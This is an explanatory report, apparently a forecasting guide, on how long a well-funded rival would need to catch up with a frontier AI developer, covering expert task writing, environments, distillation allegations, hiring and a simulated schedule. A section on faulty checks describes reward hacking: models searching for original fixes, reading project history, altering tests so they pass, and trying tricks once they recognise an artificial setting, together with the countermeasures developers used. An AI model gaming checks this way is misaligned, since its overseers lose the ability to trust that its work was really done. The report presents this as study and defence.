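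The prices also give a rough idea of the labour. If an expert's time costs $100 an hour, a $1,000 task takes ten hours to write, solve and check. Ten thousand such tasks take 100,000 hours, so 300 experts working 20 hours a week would need about 17 weeks. If reviewers reject a third of the tasks and the experts replace them, the work would take about 25 weeks.

Spending a lot of money shortens this work less than one might expect. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy and the main bottleneck is managing them and checking their work. Another interviewee worried that contractors secretly use AI models to do the work. A company that hires 1,000 experts in its first month will probably get a lot of tasks it can't use.

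### How faulty checks teach a model to cheat

Training rewards any output that passes the check, so if the model finds a way to pass without doing the task, it learns to use that trick more often. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Hard tasks are especially risky because the formula for advantage gives a success more weight the rarer it is. Suppose that out of 64 attempts, 63 are honest and fail, and one passes by cheating. The cheating attempt's advantage is 7.9, more than four times the advantage of each success in the earlier example. Microsoft AI's filters would drop such a task because too few attempts pass, but several people told Barber and Denain that they accept tasks with success rates of 2% or 3%.

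Microsoft AI found three common ways for the model to cheat on its coding tasks. Because the tasks came from public projects, the model could search the internet for the original fix. It could also find the fix in the project's stored history, or change the tests so that they passed. Microsoft AI blocked most internet access, deleted the later history, hid the tests until grading and restored any test files the model had altered. It admits that other ways to cheat remain, and it uses AI models and people to review the model's attempts.

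Thinking Machines Lab first scored written answers against a checklist of points that a good answer should contain. A model can gain points under this method by listing many plausible facts, since some may match the checklist. The lab therefore added a second grader that searches the web to check each factual claim and deducts points for false ones.

Dmytro Dzhulgakov, who helped to train the coding model Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that "models love to cheat." His colleague Federico Cassano describes the model recognizing that it is in an artificial setting and trying tricks there. A better model can find tricks that a weaker one missed, so a developer can't finish repairing the tasks before training starts. If each cycle of training, reviewing attempts and repairing tasks takes two weeks, five cycles take ten weeks.

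Developers can catch the simplest faults earlier. Microsoft AI checks that each coding task fails when the model changes nothing and passes with the known solution. For science, it looks for questions where its strongest model usually disagrees with the recorded answer. A judge then compares the two answers without knowing which is which, and Microsoft AI drops the question if the judge prefers the model's answer.

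### Training specialists side by side

A rival could save time by training specialists in parallel, as Microsoft AI did. If the three training programmes took four, three and three months, one team would need ten months to do them in sequence. Separate teams could finish in four months and spend perhaps one more month combining the specialists. Training in parallel requires more chips at once and enough experienced people to lead each team.

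After combining its specialists, Microsoft AI gave the resulting model a short final round of reinforcement learning. That round included some mathematics and coding, because the model otherwise slowly lost some of its ability to reason.

A team can also start reinforcement learning before the final base model is ready. Microsoft AI found that about a million successful attempts were enough to carry the gains from one reinforcement learning run over to a newer base model, a method it used to recover from collapsed runs. A rival can therefore practise on an early base model, fix its environments, and transfer much of the progress when the main pretraining run ends. This can save months, but only if the reinforcement learning software already works.

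### What a newcomer can buy

Post-training depends on five main assets, and some are much easier to acquire than others. The times in the table are judgements that assume the company has plenty of money.

| Asset | Difficulty of replicating it | Time to a first useful version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparisons from paid raters | Low, though quality varies | 2 to 3 months |
| Tasks written by experts | Medium, because checking them is slow | 3 to 6 months |
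| Environments | Low for ordinary coding, high for complex business software | 2 to 6 months |
| Feedback from millions of users | Very high without a popular product | A year or more |
| A written standard of good behaviour | Low to draft, high to apply well | 1 month for a draft, then repeated revision |

A rival could probably buy most of this. Vendors sell to more than one developer, and SemiAnalysis believes that Surge supplies Moonshot AI and Z.ai in China as well as American companies. It credits access to such environments with much of the improvement in Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. Some material is also free. The *INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes a model that Prime Intellect released along with its reinforcement learning software and all its environments. On one coding test, the model beat Z.ai's post-trained version of the same base model by 8%.

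Inkling gives some support to this view. Thinking Machines Lab had no mass-market chatbot to learn from, yet in the lab's own comparison, Inkling scored 79.8% on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions, against 72.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 63.5% for Claude Fable 5. This suggests that a company can teach a model to follow instructions without millions of users. Inkling fell well behind both models on long professional and coding tasks, though a weaker base model may explain part of that gap.

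The opposing case is that a rival cannot buy the most useful data. A developer with users can see what people ask for, which paid raters have to guess. When OpenAI began work on InstructGPT, it had few suitable requests from customers, so it paid contractors to invent them. Later, most of the requests came from customers. Companies with popular products can also show users two answers and record which one they prefer. If a service has 100 million weekly users and one in a thousand makes such a choice each week, it collects a million comparisons in ten weeks without paying raters.

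Usage data can partly make up for a lack of other resources. SemiAnalysis credits it with letting the coding companies Cursor and Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's budget. Microsoft AI uses Copilot logs to find the kinds of requests its model handles badly, then collects more data on them. A newcomer could pay people to use an early version of its model for their daily work, but this would cover far fewer people and uses.

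Human judgement is also hard to buy. Lambert notes that vendors have limited capacity and favour large, well-known customers, and that developers waste some of the millions they spend on data. He argues that a team needs a working post-training recipe before it can use human data. Some companies publish the behaviour they want from their models but normally keep their detailed instructions to raters secret. A rival can copy a public rule that answers should be honest and helpful, but it has to decide for itself what raters should do when an honest answer is unwelcome or a helpful one is risky.

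Microsoft AI's style guide shows that a standard is easier to write than to apply. The guide specifies little preamble, few emojis and no flattery, which anyone could write down in a day. Microsoft AI then had to turn these preferences into scores. It found that a judge with only three grades (0, 1 and 2) worked better than more detailed scoring because it was harder for the model to exploit. A developer has to run experiments on its own model to learn such things.

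The first case is stronger for a rival that wants to match a leader's scores on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. The second matters more if people must also prefer the rival's model in a blind comparison, as the test for the hypothetical company requires. Even then, usage data doesn't guarantee success. Microsoft had Copilot's users, but raters still preferred Claude Opus 4.6 to its model by 52% to 43%. A lack of users should therefore add a few months and some risk of failure to a forecast.

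### A range for post-training

A well-funded team whose leaders have done this work before should allow 6 to 11 months. The team spends the first three to five months choosing vendors, writing guidelines and building the first environments, which it can do while others prepare the software and pretrain the model. The remaining three to six months begin once the first good base model is ready. Feedback rounds and specialist training take two to four months, and combining the specialists and fixing whatever that breaks takes another one or two.

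Inkling provides a check on the second part. A small team began its post-training in mid-January 2026 and the model came out six months later, which is at the top of the range. Some preparation began earlier, since Thinking Machines Lab's *Training Data Documentation* dates the company's first data collection to 2025. The team saved some time by starting with examples from other companies' open models.

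A team that is new to post-training should allow 9 to 14 months, of which 5 to 8 come after the base model is finished. The extra time covers poor early data orders and at least one long run the team has to discard because the model learned to cheat. The hypothetical company belongs in this group unless it hires experienced leaders, in which case the range is 6 to 11 months from the date they arrive.

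## Adjusting for what the rival can copy, hire or learn from the leader's model

The ranges so far are for a rival that does most of the work itself, with help from free software and open data. The rival may also be able to read the leader's papers, hire the leader's staff and train on answers from the leader's model. Each shortcut saves time on only some jobs.

A shortcut can reduce the rebuild time without reducing the lag. Epoch AI points out that a rival with less computing power gains ground only if a shortcut helps it more than it helps the leader. If a published method makes everyone's training twice as efficient, a newcomer finishes sooner, but a leader with ten times as much computing power keeps that advantage.

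### Published methods

OpenAI published the settings it used to train GPT-3, such as how much each update changes the model. Without them, anyone copying GPT-3 would have had to find good settings by experiment. Ben Cottier estimated in 2022 that publishing the settings saved an imitator 8% of the computation for the whole project, with a 90% range of 1% to 20%. He guessed that it shortened EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX project by about two weeks.

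OpenAI did not publish its training code. Cottier guessed that the code would have saved EleutherAI about two months but Meta AI only two weeks, because Meta AI had more engineers and more experienced ones. A forecaster should therefore assume that published code saves a weak team more time than it saves a strong one.

Papers also spare a rival the work of inventing methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used to pretrain Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he estimated how many operations the experiments in the original paper took. These are some of his estimates:

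| Innovation | Purpose | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer (2017) | The basic design of modern language models | 4 × 10¹⁹ |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Does one of the slowest calculations in a Transformer faster | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (2022) | Show how to divide computation between a larger model and more data | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Divides a model into many small experts | 1.2 × 10²³ |
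| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10²³ |

Nine of the 36 took almost no operations, because they do the same mathematics more efficiently and need only short tests. Some of those tests still need a lot of hardware. The 2021 paper on combining ways to split a model came out before Meta AI built OPT-175B, and its tests used chips with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

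Barnett's estimates add up to about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole list, less than half of what DeepSeek needed to train V3. The hypothetical company with 50,000 chips could repeat all those experiments in about 17 hours at 20% utilisation. The true total was higher because Barnett could not count failed experiments, but even 20 times as much computation would take only about two weeks. The innovations on the list appeared between 2014 and 2024, so the papers save a rich rival years of research into which ideas work, but little computing time.

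New methods are taking more computation to develop. Barnett found that operations per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding nine innovations that took almost none. If that continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations. A rival with only 2,048 chips of the kind assumed earlier would need two weeks for each one, so copying will save it more time than it does now.

Barnett also found that about half the innovations would have been possible with eight H100s, and concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow a rival country's research on methods. Epoch AI is more sceptical that a rival with few chips can out-innovate the leader, noting that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of chips, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Barnett's evidence is good for estimating the compute needed to come up with an idea and first test it,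 but weaker for the compute needed to make it work in a frontier model, because his count often leaves out later tests at full scale.

His list also excludes post-training and everything closed developers keep secret. A rival that reads every paper still has to work out what the leader has done since it stopped publishing.

### Knowing that something is possible

A leader that publishes no details still reveals what its model can do. Rivals then know that the problem has a solution and can assign more people to it.

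AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, is a well-documented example from outside language models. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team had built a similar program, RoseTTAFold. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods, which DeepMind published on the same day as the team's own paper. On a standard measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90%, according to Epoch AI's reading of the published charts. RoseTTAFold used about half as much computation.

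The academics' laboratory had worked on protein structure for many years, so seven months is a precedent for an established rival rather than a newcomer. They also did not match the original, so a forecaster who needs the rival to match the leader should allow more than seven months.

Cottier guessed that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a 90% range of one to 18 months. Epoch AI has heard second-hand that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after o1's announcement. If that is true, a strong team can work out a method much faster than the months between releases suggest.

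This saving doesn't apply to the hypothetical company, which wants to match a public model and so knows from the start that the job is possible. The saving matters when a leader has an ability it hasn't announced, because rivals may not start looking for it.

### Hiring

An experienced researcher brings knowledge that papers leave out, such as which ideas failed, what a healthy training run looks like and which fault to suspect first. But they can't legally bring their old employer's code, data or experimental records, and their knowledge of its methods starts to go out of date as soon as they leave.

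The earlier ranges give a rough estimate of the time this knowledge saves. Hiring people who have built training software before saves two to five months, even after allowing three months to find them. In post-training, experience saves about two months of the work that remains after the base model is finished.

Hiring a few star researchers is not enough for a rival to catch up with the leader. In the July 2026 podcast *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand say that American companies building open models have realised how hard it is to beat Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on their own internal tests. Lambert attributes this to "institutional expertise", meaning what an organisation learns by training one model after another. For example, Thinking Machines began with former OpenAI staff and still needed 17 months to release a model that was behind the frontier.

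Leaders can hire too, and they usually pay more. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Hiring therefore helps a rich newcomer more than it helps a Chinese company trying to catch up with the American leaders.

### What distillation can transfer

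In distillation, a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that the term used to have a narrower technical meaning. In the original 2015 method, the student learns the probability the teacher gives to every possible output, such as 70% for "yes", 20% for "perhaps" and 10% for "no". A rival that sees only the finished answer gets less information, because it learns only that the teacher wrote "yes".

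DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 as a teacher for several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. Epoch AI compares their scores on AIME and MATH, which test mathematics, and on GPQA, which tests graduate-level science:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
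| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student kept 95% of the teacher's score on MATH but only 69% on GPQA. GPQA's science questions probably require more stored knowledge, and a small model has less room for it.

DeepSeek needed very little data for distillation, about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens in all. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 64 chips could train the 32-billion-parameter student on this data once in about eight hours. But distillation added a way of reasoning to students that Alibaba had already pretrained on trillions of tokens, so a rival without a base model would have to pretrain one first.

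How much computation distillation saves depends on the test. For the Qwen students, Epoch AI found a saving of several times on GPQA and of more than a hundred times on MATH. Epoch AI is more interested in the saving across many skills, but its evidence for that is limited. Part of that evidence is GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI distilled from a larger model. Its speed suggests that it plausibly has several times fewer parameters than GPT-5, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. GPT-5-mini does much worse than GPT-5 on other tests, especially when it has to recall facts.

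From such cases, Epoch AI weakly guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power by several times but doesn't close it.

### What American developers have alleged

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers without permission. The next table gives Anthropic's counts of exchanges (requests and their answers). Its token figures assume 10,000 tokens per exchange, a guess Epoch AI takes from Nathan Lambert.

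| Developer | Alleged exchanges | Approximate tokens | Main abilities sought |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | Reasoning, and grading answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion | Agent work, coding, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion | Agentic coding and tool use |

Epoch AI used a lower count of 10 million exchanges for MiniMax and estimated that they contained 100 billion tokens. That is 25 times as much as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, and Lambert thinks it could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek allegedly collected less than half as much from Claude as it used for those smaller models, so Claude's answers can explain little of DeepSeek's progress unless DeepSeek chose them very well.

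Anthropic also says that when it released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. If so, a rival can start distilling a new model within a day of its release, though it still has to train and test its own.

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Anthropic then accused Alibaba in June, and a Chinese expert quoted in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) replied that the whole industry uses distillation. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made a similar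 charge against Moonshot AI that month. China's commerce ministry says the American government's accusations have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

After a White House adviser accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3, the most specific reply came from Randy Xian, a Moonshot AI employee. Xian wrote that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 came out on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot AI must have trained a frontier model in 15 days (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Two weeks is too short to pretrain and finish such a model, but long enough to add a late round of supervised examples. Moonshot AI could also have learned from earlier Claude models. The dates therefore rule out Fable 5 as the main source of Kimi K3's ability, but they don't rule out distillation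 in general.

### How much of the catching up distillation explains

Anthropic says that the three companies' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. Just Security likewise concludes that China's gains in efficiency "did not rest on engineering alone". Anthropic supports export controls, which would look ineffective if rivals caught up through their own research, so this explanation helps its case. Its counts are evidence that the companies used Claude but do not measure how much their models improved as a result.

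Other observers give more credit to the Chinese developers. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) calls frontier models' answers a fantastic way to start training a model to reason, but predicts that losing access to them would not do Chinese developers massive harm. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, argues that distillation alone cannot explain why the gap between Kimi K3 and the best American models is so narrow, and points to China's talent and resources.

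Lambert and Brand make the most detailed case that training on a model's answers is not enough to match it. They accept that Chinese developers use American models' answers as supervised examples early in post-training, and say this can gain "a few months on a specific domain". But they note that anyone can now train on the answers of GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, and that many companies would have matched those models if this were enough.

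The strongest model may not make the best teacher. The best open collection of reasoning examples comes from QwQ-32B, an old model by 2026 standards. When researchers replaced its answers with those of stronger models, the models trained on them did not reliably improve. Nobody knows why, though Lambert suspects that the developer may also have to repeat mid-training.

The harder disagreement is about reinforcement learning. The technology writer Ben Thompson argues that distillation becomes more useful as developers do more reinforcement learning, because a rival can use the leader's model to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be far too expensive and slow, but a rival may be able to afford it. If a run has 30 million attempts, as Inkling's did, and the grader reads 10,000 tokens of each at an assumed $10 per million tokens, grading costs $3 million, or $30 million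 at 100,000 tokens per attempt.

Speed and volume are stronger objections, since even the cheaper case requires 300 billion tokens, more than twice MiniMax's alleged total. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of using Claude as a grader, but the 150,000 exchanges it alleged would cover only 0.5% of such a run. Lambert is therefore probably right about the large runs, but a rival could still use the leader's model to check a sample or to train a cheaper grader of its own.

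Microsoft AI raises a different objection, that capabilities should be "learned, not inherited". It concedes that inherited abilities are faster to acquire, but argues that an imitator struggles to adapt to new situations. Its announcement describes no experiment comparing the two approaches. Inkling is some evidence against a strong version of the claim. Its supervised training began with answers from Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, but it still improved afterwards through millions of its own attempts.

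A reasonable estimate is that distillation saves an established rival two to six months if it has access to the leader's latest model. The lower end is based on Lambert and Brand's "few months", which applies to one domain at a time. The upper end is based on Epoch AI's guess of a threefold saving in computation, which equals about five to seven months by the earlier conversion. A newcomer without a base model saves less, because it spends most of its time on pretraining and reinforcement learning software.

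### If leaders keep their best models to themselves

A rival can learn from the leader's model only if it has access to it. Lambert and Brand expect the most capable models to become less accessible, and point to the restrictions on Mythos for hacking and on other models for biology. Epoch AI lists the same possibility among the limits of distillation.

A complete cut-off would matter most to a rival with few chips. In the earlier example, distillation and yearly growth in chips let a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power catch up in about six months, rather than the eleven it would need without distillation.

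The real effect would probably be smaller. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent companies and milder for large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have their own data from devices and video. Rivals could also distill from other models. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* notes that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT as teacher models.

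Leaders may also pass on some of the abilities of models they withhold, because they routinely distil their large models into cheaper ones for customers, and a rival can train on those. To prevent this, a leader would have to stop selling products based on its best work, which few companies could afford for long. A rival that stole a model's parameters would get around any restriction, but it would still lack the data, software and staff needed to build the next model.

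### Can AI rediscover secret methods?

A rival could instead use AI agents to reinvent the methods that leaders no longer publish. In a July 2026 study, agents could do the engineering in AI research but struggled with other critical parts. A second model, run with different supporting software, failed in the same ways.

Prime Intellect asked agents running on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 to improve a training method without using the internet. The agents made progress, and some models were much better than others at choosing experiments and interpreting noisy results. But every successful change resembled something already in the literature.

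For now, a forecaster should not subtract any time for rediscovery by agents, although a determined rival could run many of them for months and newer models may do much better. Agents already shorten the coding work, but the estimate for training software includes that saving.

### Counting each saving once

The savings to subtract depend on how the forecaster made the original estimate. A measured lag already includes every shortcut the rival has used, so subtracting months for distillation would count that saving twice. The forecaster should change the figure only if the rival gains or loses a shortcut. Estimates based on past rebuilds also include some shortcuts, since xAI and Thinking Machines both hired experienced people and Thinking Machines used other models' answers.

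An estimate built up from separate parts needs more care:

1. Write each shortcut next to the job it shortens, and check whether the time for that job already assumes it.
2. If two shortcuts solve the same problem, subtract only the larger saving. Suppose a paper would save three months of work on reinforcement learning, and a new employee who knows the same method would save four. Together they save about four months, not seven.
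3. Count a saving as less computation or as fewer months, but not both. If distillation has already made the training run shorter, it should not also reduce the total.
4. Keep the time for work that the shortcut can't do. Supervised examples from another model don't build environments or fix faulty checks.

The table applies these rules to the hypothetical company, which is not allowed to train on the leader's outputs but may use other companies' open-weight models as teachers. The last saving in the table is an estimate based on judgement.

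| Shortcut | Saving | How to count it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods and free software | Years of research | Subtract nothing, because every range assumes them |
| Open datasets | 7 to 14 months compared with licensed text | Subtract nothing, because the 3 to 6 months for data assume them |
| Experienced hires | 2 to 5 months on software and about 2 after the base model | Use the ranges for experienced teams and add the time spent hiring |
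| Examples from open-weight models | Up to 1 month of post-training | Subtract once |

If the company hires experienced leaders, its post-training range changes from 6–11 months to 5–11 months, counted from the date they arrive. The upper end stays the same because Thinking Machines also started with another model's answers and still needed six months after pretraining.

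## Combining the parts into a forecast and checking it

The rich company from the first section has 50,000 working chips but nobody who has trained a language model. Its fixed target is the best public model of 1 December 2026. The earlier estimates cover how long each part of its project should take. To turn them into a date, a forecaster has to work out which parts can run at the same time and which have to wait for others.

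### The schedule

Each 80% range in the table leaves a 10% chance that the task takes less time and a 10% chance that it takes more. The medians are closer to the short end because a task can overrun by more than it can finish early.

| Task | Has to wait for | Median, months | 80% range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire experienced leaders | Nothing | 3 | 2–4.5 |
| Obtain chips | Already done | 0 | 0 |
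| Build the training software | The leaders | 4.2 | 3–6 |
| Prepare the pretraining data | The leaders | 4.2 | 3–6 |
| Order human feedback and build the first environments | The leaders | 3.9 | 3–5 |
| Run small-scale experiments and rehearsals | Software and data | 2 | 1.3–3 |
| Pretrain the model | Rehearsals | 2.2 | 1.6–3 |
| Post-train the model | The base model, feedback and environments | 3.5 | 2–6 |
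| Run the final tests | The finished model | 1 | 0.5–2 |

Most of these ranges come from the estimates for each part. The range for rehearsals is based on Arcee, which trained two smaller models for about 45 and 30 days before its main run. The ranges for hiring and for the final tests are guesses.

The critical path is the chain of dependent tasks that sets the shortest possible duration. Here it runs from hiring to software or data work, whichever finishes later, then through rehearsals, pretraining, post-training and tests. Work on feedback is not on the critical path because the company needs its raters and environments only when it has a base model, about nine months after the leaders arrive. Preparing them takes about four months, which leaves about five to spare.

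Speeding up one task can therefore save much less time than it seems to. If AI agents wrote all the training software in a day, the company would still have to wait for its data, so the project would finish only about three weeks sooner.

The company also needs enough chip time to meet this schedule. A 51-day pretraining run takes about 12% of the 14 months between the leaders' arrival and the finished model. OpenAI used 9.6% of its research computing on final runs and Z.ai used 12.3%, so the company has just enough chip time if it devotes as large a share to experiments as Z.ai did. With half as many chips, it would have to cut its experiments or accept a delay.

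### Why medians don't add up

Suppose a project has four independent tasks that run in parallel, each with a median of 6 months and an 80% range of 4 to 9 months. The chance that all four are finished within 6 months is only ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 6%. For an even chance that all four are finished, each one needs an 84% chance of being finished, because 0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5. A task with this range reaches 84% at about 8.2 months, so that is the median for the slowest of the four.

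The company has two such tasks, software and data, to finish before its rehearsals. Each takes a median of 4.2 months, but the median time until both are finished is 4.9 months.

Adding up the medians of tasks done in sequence causes a smaller error of the same kind. Long overruns are more likely than equally large savings, so the median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians. The medians on the critical path add up to 15.9 months, but the median of the total is 17.3 months.

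Adding up the ends of the ranges causes a different error by making the total range too wide. The short ends add up to about 10 months and the long ends to about 24. If the tasks are independent, they are very unlikely to all go well or all go badly, so the 80% range for the total is only 14 to 21 months.

### Simulating the project

That calculation leaves out the possibility that the main pretraining run may fail, as Arcee's early attempts did. For a new team, a one-in-three chance of a failure that adds two to five months seems reasonable, though few developers publish their failures. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent, but a badly managed company will probably be slow at everything.

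A simulation can handle both, and a spreadsheet is enough:

1. For each task, draw a random duration from its range. One convenient formula is median × e^(σz), where σ = ln(long end ÷ short end) ÷ 2.56 and z is a random number from the standard bell curve. For the training software, σ = ln(6 ÷ 3) ÷ 2.56 = 0.27.
2. Take the longer of the software and data durations, then add the durations of the tasks in sequence.
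3. In one trial out of three, add the cost of a failed run.
4. Multiply the total by one more random number, with a median of 1 and an 80% range of 0.8 to 1.25, to represent how well the company is run.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the totals. The 5,000th is the median, and the 1,000th and 9,000th mark the 80% range.

In one trial, hiring might take 2.6 months, software 5.1, data 3.9, rehearsals 1.8, pretraining 2.3, a failed run 3.4, post-training 4.0 and tests 0.9. Data finishes before software and adds nothing, so the total is 20.1 months. If the company is run slightly worse than average, giving a last multiplier of 1.05, the total becomes 21.1 months.

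With these inputs, the median is about 18 months and the 80% range is about 13 to 25 months, assuming the company eventually succeeds. About 70% of the start-ups that tried reached a fixed target. A profitable company is less likely to run out of money than they were, but it also has to win a blind comparison, which Microsoft's model lost to Claude Opus 4.6. The first difference raises the chance of success and the second lowers it, so the forecast uses 70%.

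| Months after the decision | Chance of success by then, if it ever succeeds | Overall chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 4% | 3% |
| 15 | 20% | 14% |
| 18 | 47% | 33% |
| 21 | 71% | 50% |
| 24 | 86% | 60% |
| 30 | 98% | 69% |

The chance that the company has succeeded reaches 50% after about 21 months but never reaches 90%. If the company had a 95% chance of eventually succeeding, it would reach the 90% mark after about 27 months. For anyone who needs a 90% date, finding out whether the managers might give up is therefore more useful than refining the estimate for any one task.

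### Comparing the forecast with past rebuilds

Past rebuilds suggest 12 to 24 months for a company like this one, with a 50% overall chance of finishing within about 21 months. The schedule gives almost the same answer. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the schedule's task ranges are based partly on the same companies.

Testing part of the schedule against one case is more informative. Rehearsals, pretraining, post-training and tests take about nine months in the schedule, and Thinking Machines says it developed Inkling in less than nine. But Inkling's post-training took six months, the long end of the range, so the earlier stages must have been quicker than the schedule assumes. Inkling was also well short of the frontier, and a better model might have taken longer.

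The two methods often disagree. Suppose a company's plan gives 9 months and comparable cases give 18. The forecaster should first look for work the plan leaves out, such as hiring, supplier contracts and a failed run, and then check whether the company has something the comparable ones lacked, such as a good base model, which would justify a shorter time. If a gap remains, the forecaster can blend the two figures and give the cases more weight, since they include problems that nobody planned for. With two thirds of the weight on the cases, the blend is 9^(1/3) × 18^(2/3) ≈ 14 months. The range should still include both original figures.

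### When matching an old model doesn't close the gap

This forecast assumes a fixed target. If the company takes 18 months to match today's frontier model, it will still be 18 months behind. If the frontier keeps rising at its recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, it will be 21 points higher by then.

An established rival can also keep matching models without getting any closer. For any two levels of ability,

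new lag = old lag + rival's time between the levels − leader's time between the levels

Suppose the leader releases model A in January and a better model B in July. The rival matches A in July, so its lag is six months. If it matches B the following January, it is still six months behind, even though it has improved a great deal. If it doesn't match B until March, its lag has grown to eight months, despite the same improvement.

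### A model of a follower

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, presents a mathematical model of this chase. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, wants to know how long the United States and China could keep an agreement to pause AI development. For that, he needs to estimate how quickly a follower would catch a leader that had stopped. In his model,

follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's ability − follower's ability)

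The last term is diffusion, meaning everything the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Diffusion weakens as the gap narrows and reaches zero when the two are level, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down as it approaches.

Gan starts with a follower that is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the lead at 4 to 8 months and the catch-up time at about 12. In the simplest version of the model, own research runs at a constant speed and

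catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from own research at the moment the leader stops. A follower that keeps pace six months behind closes a sixth of the original gap in the first month or so. To stretch the catch-up to 12 months, u has to be about 3.9, which means that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's progress. The follower then closes 69% of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. In the full version, where research speeds up as models improve, δ is 10.6% a month and diffusion initially supplies 81%.

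Gan also calculates that a follower that learned nothing from the leader would need 0.71 of the leader's research capacity to stay six months behind. A follower that repeats the leader's progress six months later needs the capacity the leader had six months earlier. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research capacity grows with its square root. Six months earlier, the leader therefore had half its current computing power and √0.5 ≈ 0.71 of its current research capacity.

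The 0.71 figure follows from the assumptions and is not a measurement. It would be 0.84 if computing power doubled only once a year, and 0.5 if the follower were 12 months behind instead of six.

### Testing the assumptions

The follower's own research looks too weak in Gan's main example, where it equals what 1.7% of the leader's computing power would produce. In 2025, Z.ai spent about one-eleventh (9%) as much as Anthropic on research computing. The square root of one-eleventh is 0.30, which is 42% of the 0.71 that a follower needs without diffusion. Diffusion would then have to supply only the other 58% of the follower's progress. Gan's results for similar followers imply a catch-up time of about nine months instead of 12.

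That correction assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of computing power. If it grew in direct proportion instead, a follower without diffusion would need half the leader's capacity. Z.ai's 9% would then be 18% of what it needed, and diffusion would supply the other 82%, much as in Gan's main example. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI research well enough to choose between these answers.

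The assumption that diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap is also hard to test, because leaders rarely stop advancing. The closest case is GPT-4, which stayed on top of Epoch AI's index for about a year, consistent with a catch-up time of 12 months. But o1 stayed on top for little more than three months, so a single value of δ does not fit both a huge pretraining run (GPT-4) and a new training method (o1).

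Gan describes his numbers as an illustrative scenario rather than estimates, but the model is useful for comparing policies. The follower's catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 14.9 if it learned half as quickly from the leader, but only to 13.3 if its research capacity grew half as fast. The model also shows how a measured lag can mislead. When both sides pause but keep adding chips, the gap in ability stays the same, but the time the follower would need to close it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two.

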